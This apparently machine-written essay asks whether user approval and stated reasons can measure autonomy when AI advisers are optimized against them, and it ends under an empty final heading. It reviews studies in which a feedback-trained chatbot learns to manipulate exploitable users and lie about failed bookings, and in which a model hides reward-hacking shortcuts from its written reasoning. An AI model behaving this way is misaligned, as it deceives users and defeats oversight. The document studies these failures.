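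The example gives endorsement some value of its own. If endorsement mattered only as a sign of the capacity to reconsider, value would be y alone and would end at zero. Neth points out that the first theorem covers such cases too, because its proof requires only that the proxy rise with the features it measures. If endorsement is all that matters, as it roughly is for Frankfurt, value is x alone, Minimal Balance fails, and the adviser has done what it should. Anyone applying these theorems to autonomy must therefore have already decided that something matters besides what the proxy measures.

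### Rare errors and heavy tails

How badly a proxy fails also depends on its rare, very large errors. A distribution has a light tail if extreme values almost never occur, as with people's heights, and a heavy tail if they occur occasionally, as with fortunes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats optimization as keeping only the top fraction of scores and examines what happens to the goal as that fraction shrinks. In most of the paper's cases, the proxy's error is independent of the goal.

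If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and so light-tailed, the correlation between score and goal among the top scores falls very slowly towards zero as selection gets stronger, while the goal itself keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this benign. If the goal has a ceiling and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the goal rises at first and then falls back to its level without selection, because a huge error becomes a likelier explanation for a huge score than high quality. If the goal has the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent proxy for it even under extreme selection.

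El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how strictly one can safely select by a measure when its error has a heavy tail. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which is high for a survey, selecting much more strictly than the top half may already do harm. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

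These figures don't apply directly to a five-point survey. Scores can't exceed five, so the error can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Instead, nearly everyone scores five and the survey stops distinguishing between people, as in the second row of the table. The tails matter more when a developer trains the adviser on a model that predicts ratings, because such a model's scores may have no upper limit.

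*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines a common safeguard, in which developers penalize a system for drifting too far from its original behaviour in the hope of containing errors in the measure. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true goal, relaxing the penalty can raise the true goal without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a system can behave almost exactly like the original and earn an extremely high score by occasionally producing an extreme error, while doing no more good than the original did. When Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two openly available reward models, the results looked mostly light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring.

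The size of the effect depends on the independence assumption, which is hard to believe in the accountant's case. Praise might inflate the scores of people who have thought very little and hardly affect those who have thought a lot, in which case the error would be largest where autonomy is lowest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. In the normal case, each extra point of score brings (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) points of the goal, where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be high where the goal is low. They find the benign pattern whenever the goal varies more than the error. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of score brings 0.8 of a point of autonomy. But if the error varies more than the goal, a negative c can make the result negative. With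 a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less autonomy, although both tails are light. The measure is misleading at every score, like the test in the last row of the table.

They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal. Selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is *lighter*. So "heavy tails are bad" is a fair summary only when the error is independent of the goal.

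In another example from Kwa and colleagues, scores are perfectly accurate for people far from average in true quality, but scores for people near the average contain a large, light-tailed error that averages zero. Almost all the extreme scores then come from people near the average. However strict the selection becomes, true quality ends up no more than one standard deviation above average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that changes what its user wants. It shows her one item per round for 100 rounds, and each item pulls her current preference towards itself. They drew 100,000 versions of the recommender and scored each one on the developers' measure and on the true measure. The developers' measure underestimated how easily her preference would change, because it gave her original taste as much weight as 50 past items when the true weight was 5. The two scores had a correlation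 of 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the developers' measure had a true score of 986, while the best available version had a true score of 56,539.

The true score in this simulation measured how close each item came to what the user wanted at that moment, even if the recommender had created that desire. So the collapse doesn't depend on any view about which preferences were authentically the user's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang rightly don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems. But it does show that a fairly strong correlation between the measure and the true score offers little protection when the optimizer can change what the person wants.

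In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance which of these patterns applies. Finding the tail of the error would require subtracting the true goal from the proxy, and nobody can write the true goal down. This seems right, and autonomy is an especially hard case because philosophers don't agree on what the goal is. Maier and colleagues also treat the harmful pattern as the plausible default, since an error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. That is a reason for caution, but it is a poor estimate of how often real proxies fail this way.

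### What happened in experiments

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models to predict the gold model's preferences from up to 90,000 comparisons, then optimized a language model against the proxy models' scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

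In one method, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed the formula d(α − βd), where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Here d measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from the original, calculated as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best stopping point erases the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of runs with up to 60,000.

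Noise alone can't explain why the gold score fell, because under purely regressional failure it would have kept rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, in which the system produces answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so they suspect that the errors depended on true quality.

Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a formula of the same kind also fits training methods that use no separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

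Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the amount of optimization a proxy can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of feedback comparisons used to build it. They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and their predicted curve fitted the results closely. Under their rule, this 500-fold increase in data roughly doubles the safe amount of optimization and raises the best achievable gain by about 40%. A company therefore can't expect to make heavy optimization safe just by surveying more users.

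These experiments probably understate the problem for autonomy. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see adversarial failure, because their models were too weak for it. The gold model was also frozen, so nothing the optimized system wrote could change how it was judged. The accountant, however, judges her own plans, and the adviser could change her preferences because it talks to her every week.

### Long runs and trade-offs

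The theorems about unmeasured features describe where optimization ends if it continues until the proxy can rise no further. Neth says explicitly that they give no rate, and that deriving one requires assumptions about the path. An adviser that took the accountant from (3, 3) to (3.58, 3) and stopped there would have helped her. A company that compares twenty versions once and then leaves its adviser alone may never get near the corner where y is zero. Her friends or a bad week at the office also affect her, and an adviser without full control may be unable to drive any feature to its minimum. The tail results have a similar limitation, since most of them describe what happens as the selected fraction approaches zero.

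The theorems also assume that measured and unmeasured features compete for the same resources. This fits an adviser that spends the last ten minutes of each conversation on reassurance instead of objections. But some people endorse a choice more firmly after hearing the best case against it. For them, the capacity to reconsider helps produce endorsement, and an adviser could increase both. The proof of the first theorem would then fail at its opening step, because lowering that capacity would also lower the proxy.

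An adviser trained on endorsement is therefore more likely to wear away people's ability to reconsider if reassurance gets more of them to say they are glad than honest objections do. Finding out which gets more requires experiments with people.

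## Do people's own reports of approval stay reliable?

People in experiments tend to give reassurance better ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one argued back. Asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. These people were more likely to say their chosen chatbot understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the arguing chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

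These people chose a conversation partner after a few minutes. They hadn't acted on any advice, and no label showed them that one of the chatbots had been instructed to agree. The accountant's gladness is different because it concerns a decision and has lasted for months. People who report endorsement can be approving of a preference, a choice or the influence that led to it, and some kinds of approval are easier to distort than others.

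### What a rating approves of

Momentary approval is how a person feels about a reply or a conversation as it ends. Retrospective endorsement is their later judgment of a choice, after living with some of its consequences. Approval of the influence is their judgment of the adviser's part in that choice, made with a fair idea of what the adviser did. The accountant could give any one of these without the others. She might love a conversation in March and regret resigning by October. She might also be delighted with teaching but furious to learn how the company chose her version of the adviser.

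Frankfurt's account concerns a person's attitude to their own desire, which a question asked months later might detect. Christman's later test concerns how the person would feel on learning how the desire arose. Neither treats liking a message as a sign that a desire is one's own. So even someone who thinks endorsement makes a preference autonomous can dismiss many of the ratings companies hold, because they measure whether people liked a message.

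AI companies have good practical reasons to collect momentary approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) list signals that a chatbot company could train on, including a thumbs up or down, whether users continue the conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they come back the next day. For Meta's chatbot, they chose the heart that users can leave on a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but hearts are easy to interpret. New users who left more of them on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week.

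Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict whether users would leave a heart on a chatbot's reply. They then rewarded a chatbot for replies that the model scored highly, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, but it was bubblier and did worse on the researchers' own measures of helpfulness and safety. Optimizing too heavily for hearts also made the chatbot keep ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart to close a conversation warmly, so these replies gave them more occasions to leave one without improving the conversation.

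Returning the next day is also an ambiguous sign of approval. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. A company could count that as approval, but it may be an effect of exposure. Han and colleagues warn that slow signals such as retention are much harder to model than heart reactions, which pushes developers back towards the quick signals.

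People's approval ratings can be more reliable when they are given after the consequences are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a customer simulated by a language model. They scored the customer's real benefit separately: −1 for buying something that lacked a needed feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for getting what she needed at the lowest available price. When the customer gave her rating at the end of the conversation, her satisfaction rose during training while her real benefit fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it when neither did. When the customer instead gave her rating after seeing a simulated outcome of her purchase, satisfaction and benefit both rose. They also found an advantage for this method in a study with human participants.

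A customer's need for 8K resolution stays the same throughout a sale, and the product either has it or doesn't. By contrast, an accountant who becomes a teacher after talking with an adviser will judge her first year of teaching partly by values that the adviser may have given her, which makes her approval less reliable. Formal objectives that score a life by its final preferences have the same weakness.

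There is little evidence on how people's ratings of chatbots change over time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart, and their ratings of trust changed most clearly. Some changed their minds after trying the chatbot's code or acting on its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked directly about regret and found no significant difference between users of personalised chatbots and users of an ordinary one. This may mean that personalisation did them no harm, or that a question about regret can't detect the harm it did.

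Approval of the influence is the hardest to collect, because the user has to know what the influence was. None of the signals that Han and colleagues list measures it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who did notice the flattery and from then on used the chatbot only for practical tasks. A company that trains on ratings would get fewer from these users, because they have stopped having the kind of conversation in which they noticed the flattery.

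### Training on users who can be fooled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated early on how badly training on user ratings can go. In four settings, they had a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to users simulated by language models. They trained it on the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings, then repeated the cycle.

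| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Say the booking went through, or steer the user away from the trip |
| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
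| Political questions | A user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the third setting, the simulated user acted on the advice, enjoyed the result and then gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation. This is a crude form of retrospective endorsement, and the model learned to exploit it too, because the user enjoyed the result before the costs appeared. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it shows that asking people later helps only if they are asked after the costs have appeared.

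At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which seems unrealistic for therapy, where many people value being told a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users were exploitable. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished them by background details, such as signs of heavy dependence on the chatbot. The effect remained when the details didn't describe anyone as gullible.

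Targeting like this barely shows up in an average. If training raises the share of good ratings among the exploitable 2% from 30% to 95% and changes nothing for anyone else, the overall share rises by 1.3 percentage points, which looks like a modest product improvement. An auditor who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13% chance of seeing no exploitable users. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and toxicity.

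The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had a second AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to ask users whether they really wanted to make the trip. This is harder to catch because a good travel agent might ask the same thing.

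Experiments with simulated users can show what training does with exploitable ratings, but not how many real people give such ratings. Simulated users also have no life after the conversation and no settled preferences for an adviser to change, so these experiments can't show whether manufactured approval ever becomes sincere. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters even if only a very small minority of users is exploitable, and that another group found models learning to mislead human annotators. This is a fair defence of the mechanism, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is in deployed chatbots. Meta's live test, with its hearts and bubbly tone, suggests that the everyday version can be much milder.

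### Ratings in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions have since studied how real users rate Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic or her actions don't fit her values. A value judgment is inauthentic if it doesn't reflect her own values, meaning her lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In their example, someone who thinks a forest matters discusses a building project with an AI and, under pressure she doesn't notice, comes to believe that economic needs should override protecting the forest.

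This definition works well when the person's values don't change. It is less clear how to apply it if a year of conversation changed the accountant's values. Choosing to teach would then fit her new values but perhaps not her old ones, and the definition doesn't specify which set counts.

Researchers can seldom tell what someone values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential* for disempowerment, such as a user letting the chatbot make her moral judgments. They used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, though still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less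 than 1% of those about software development. The accountant's conversations would be closer to those about relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments. However, the method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would have missed a user whose judgment the chatbot had changed so completely that she saw nothing wrong.

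To study approval, they used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. Where harm seemed to have occurred, users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, while those with distorted value judgments or actions rated theirs well below average.

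The researchers often identified distorted values and actions by expressions of regret, such as a user saying of a message she had sent that "it wasn't me". People who say they regret a conversation can be expected to rate it badly, so the low ratings don't show that people generally notice when a chatbot has led them away from their values. The researchers counted distorted beliefs even when users expressed no regret, and most of the people who held those beliefs kept them. The low ratings show that approval drops once someone sees the problem, and the high ratings suggest that it may not drop before then.

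These ratings are also limited because only some users leave them, each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also note that the pattern could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People let doctors and coaches direct them without losing their autonomy, and a user who wants a firm answer about her marriage may know exactly what she is asking for. The ratings can't be used to distinguish her from someone who has stopped trusting her own judgment.

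Developers don't have to train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, however. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering ones by much. The raw ratings would have suggested a stronger incentive towards disempowerment, so careful preference training may remove some of it. However, the AI grader that classified the replies was noisy.

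### What flattery does to judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, could say more about cause and effect because they randomly assigned people to different replies. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

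People who talked to the agreeable chatbot were 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. The effects on judgment were larger in these experiments. When they wrote to the other person, about 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

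One of these experiments also varied whether people believed a reply came from an AI or a person. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it changed their judgment of the conflict just as much. Someone's low opinion of an adviser is therefore weak evidence that the adviser hasn't influenced them.

The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct. Ibrahim and colleagues did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering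 chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but this result makes it doubtful that flattery explains the whole effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a different downside over a longer period. For three weeks, participants discussed personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day. Those who used the flattering one consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The drop is small, but ratings of the chatbot would not have revealed it, because it concerned participants' interactions with other people.

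This evidence doesn't prove that training on approval causes chatbots to flatter people. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented families of models for sycophancy in three ways at each stage of training. The models first learned from huge amounts of text, then from example answers that developers had selected. After these stages, and before any training on preferences between replies, they already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

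*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training can make sycophancy worse, but the result depends on flattering replies being overrepresented among high-reward replies. The two findings are compatible, since that condition may hold for some training data and not others. Yang and colleagues also studied preference data that developers prepared in advance, which is quite different from the reactions of people using a live product.

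Their result weakens the hope that people's approval stays reliable as long as nobody optimizes for it. If much of the flattery comes from earlier training, a company could ignore every thumbs up and still release an adviser that distorts the accountant's approval.

### Clicks that websites designed

Human designers were optimizing for people's approval well before chatbots, and European lawmakers had to decide when that approval counted as valid consent. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a website needs a visitor's consent before it stores or reads cookies it doesn't strictly need, such as those used to track her for advertising. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and to involve a clear affirmative act. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The owner of a site that earns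 money from tracking wants as many visitors as possible to click "accept", and can test different banners just as the accountant's adviser company tested its twenty versions.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met the researchers' minimal legal conditions, which ruled out pre-ticked boxes and required refusing to be as easy as accepting. About half had no "reject all" button anywhere. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

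Hiding the "refuse" button on a website's first screen makes a click on "accept" weaker evidence of approval. Suppose half of all visitors would accept if both buttons were on that screen. Hiding "refuse" raises that to about 73%. Nearly a third of the people who clicked "accept" would have refused had both buttons been there, and the website's records don't show which ones.

The Court of Justice of the European Union had already dealt with a similar problem in 2019, in a case about Planet49, a German lottery site that ticked its cookie consent box in advance. The court held that this wasn't valid consent, partly because nobody could tell whether a visitor who left the box ticked had agreed or had not read the text. The court didn't need evidence that any particular visitor objected to cookies.

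Some websites recorded consent that visitors had not given. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) found 141 websites that registered consent before the visitor made a choice, and 27 that registered it after the visitor refused. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million at the end of 2021 because refusing cookies on their sites took several clicks and accepting them took one. In September 2025 it fined Google another €325 million, partly over cookies set while people were creating accounts, and fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million, in part because its site kept placing cookies after visitors clicked to refuse them.

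Companies found other ways to make refusal unattractive. In 2023 Meta began charging Europeans who didn't want personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million under a separate law on digital markets. That November, seven years after the regulation took effect, the Commission proposed further consent rules that would require websites to let users refuse in a single click and to wait six months before asking again.

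A cookie banner without a reject button changes what visitors click but probably has little effect on how much privacy they want, so researchers can put the button back and see how many people use it. The accountant's case is harder in this respect because, if her adviser has changed what she wants, redesigning the survey would not reveal what she would have wanted otherwise.

### Doubting a report without overriding it

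A serious objection to this suspicion is that the accountant is a competent adult who says she is glad. If researchers or regulators set that aside because they think they understand her better, they are treating her like a child in the name of her autonomy. Anyone who agrees with Frankfurt will add that her sincere approval is exactly what should be respected.

Part of the answer is that doubting a report is different from overriding it. Doubting the accountant's report means concluding less from it, whereas overriding it means acting against what she says she wants, perhaps by blocking her resignation or having the adviser steer her back to accountancy. Her friends can think that her gladness proves little about how she came to want this and still help her apply for teaching courses. But the company can't cite her five-star rating as proof that its adviser respects her autonomy. European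 cookie law is much the same: certain clicks don't count as consent, but visitors are still free to accept all cookies.

The distinction is less clear when someone else has to act on the report. If a surgeon won't operate because he doubts a patient's consent, his doubt alone keeps her from getting the operation she asked for. Such a doubt should lead fairly quickly to a further conversation or a second opinion, with some limit on how long it can delay a decision. The accountant can resign whether or not anyone believes her, so doubting her does her much less harm.

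It is better to doubt people's reports because of something about the influencer, such as whether a company rewarded its adviser for getting this answer, than because of something about the people themselves. That reason applies equally to everyone who used the adviser and doesn't insult any of them. After Williams and colleagues' result, a company might instead identify its exploitable users and discount their ratings. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Situating Vulnerability* that labelling people vulnerable stigmatises them and can become an excuse to override their own account of what they need. Labelling also gives articulate people the least protection, though they may be just as easy to exploit in a bad month.

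Refusing to train on approval still denies many users something they like, since a majority in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the agreeable chatbot. Some of them may want encouragement, as people do from a running coach. The developer could offer such a chatbot openly, with a plain description of what it does and what is known about its effects. Choosing it after reading that description would come much closer to approving of the influence. Some designers would go further and make reflective endorsement a constraint on the system itself. The participants chose between unlabelled chatbots, so we can't infer how many would still want the agreeable one after reading such a description.

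The accountant's friends can take her word that she is glad and ask her what changed her mind, without waiting for a label.

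## Do the reasons people give show that they thought for themselves?

When her friends ask what changed her mind, the accountant readily cites the explaining, the savings and the miserable partners. This looks like much better evidence than her gladness, because her friends can check it. They can look up what teachers earn, recall whether she ever enjoyed training the juniors, and ask why miserable partners are a reason to teach rather than to join a smaller firm. Someone who had merely absorbed a recommendation should have trouble with some of these checks. Philosophers who tie autonomy to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza do, can also directly use a deliberation trace, the record of her reasons.

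The trace can still mislead in two ways. She may have come up with the reasons after she formed the preference, in which case they don't explain how she formed it. Or the reasons may have shaped her preference, but the adviser chose which ones she encountered.

### Reasons composed afterwards

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the wrong face had, such as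 earrings. These explanations were about as detailed, emotional and certain as those they gave for their real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

The trick also works on political views, which matter more than which of two strangers is prettier. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) asked voters about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly altered the replies to place each voter in the opposite camp, then invited the voter to explain the altered views. Voters detected no more than 22% of the altered replies.

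In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested whether the effect of false answers lasts. They altered 140 people's answers to a political survey, and the participants corrected only about half of the changes. Some participants just confirmed their answers, while others also had to argue for them. A week later, both groups' opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and considerably more among those who had given arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

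So asking for reasons can strengthen the preference they are supposed to explain. If the adviser ended each session by asking the accountant to say in her own words why teaching suits her, it would both improve the record and strengthen her preference. Her friends might also strengthen it slightly by asking.

Choice blindness has limits, though. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran the political version in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish team, found no change in how people intended to vote. They could also tell which views were easy to manipulate and which were very hard by how confident people were and how strongly they agreed. People were less confident in altered replies than in their real ones even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans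 see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but claims only that this happened "at least momentarily". In all these experiments, some participants may have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it, in which case the true detection rates are higher.

The explanations also aren't obviously false. Someone who looks at the wrong photograph and praises the woman's smile may be giving a good reason for liking that face now, even though she is wrong about her earlier choice. That mistake would hardly matter to Frankfurt, but the accountant's friends were asking about the past when they asked what changed her mind.

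Her preference took a year to form and she holds it with confidence, so it is probably closer to the views that Rieznik and colleagues found very hard to manipulate. The experiments show that people can give fluent, specific reasons for a choice they never made, but not how often people do this when nobody has swapped anything.

### When someone scores the reasons

Nobody in these experiments was optimizing for good-sounding reasons, but researchers have measured what such pressure does to an AI model's record of its reasoning. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its answer. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to this written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score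 without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test questions.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and did not produce a released model.

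People can also learn to give nobler reasons without changing their motives. If the accountant is leaving because she can't stand her boss, and her friends wince whenever she says so, she may learn to talk about explaining things to children instead.

The parallel doesn't go much further. Google's training adjusted the system that wrote the reasoning thousands of times, according to a score. Nobody can adjust the accountant that way. The company adjusts the adviser, which can affect her reasons only by talking to her. She can also knowingly withhold a reason, whereas a model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it isn't necessarily concealing anything. And the penalty discouraged an admission, while a company would more likely reward users for having good reasons. That reward need not make the accountant less candid, because the adviser could give her good reasons that she sincerely believes.

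### True reasons that someone else selected

Suppose there are 20 true considerations about whether the accountant should teach, ten on each side. Each one in favour multiplies the odds that teaching is right for her by 1.5, and each one against divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears all 20, she stays there. If the adviser mentions only seven in favour and one against, the odds become 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, and she ends up 92% confident that she should teach.

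Everything she heard was true and she weighed it correctly, so a friend who checks her eight reasons will find nothing wrong with them. The problem is that she never heard twelve others, nine of which count against teaching, and no record of her deliberation contains those. If she had known that the adviser would pick seven points in favour of teaching whatever the overall balance, she should have given no weight to the fact that they outnumbered the points against. An adviser trying to keep her in accounting could have picked seven points against teaching instead.

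The largest experiments on persuasion by AI suggest that supplying a lot of material is what persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In most of the experiments, the persuader argued for one side of a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for weeks. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times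 as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

The AI's replies on policy averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters' replies. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made only about 12 and lost its lead over debaters who had since trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to how much they thought the other party had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

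Slowing the AI down also changed the length and pace of its messages, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. But if they did, the claims that changed a person's mind also gave her reasons to cite for the change, and someone who has just read 37 claims in favour of a policy should have little trouble naming three.

Forbidding false claims, the obvious safeguard, would probably reduce a company's influence only a little, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The rule also would not stop an adviser from selecting which true points to present, since it would allow all eight of the adviser's points about teaching.

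People can also internalise reasons that were selected for them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one arguing from moral rules and the other from consequences. Afterwards, each group leaned more towards its chatbot's way of reasoning, and most of the difference between the groups remained two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the arguments and were not just going along with them. That seems plausible, and a deliberation trace would lead us to believe the same of both groups, even though the arguments each group heard had been assigned at random.

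### Quiet mentions and open argument

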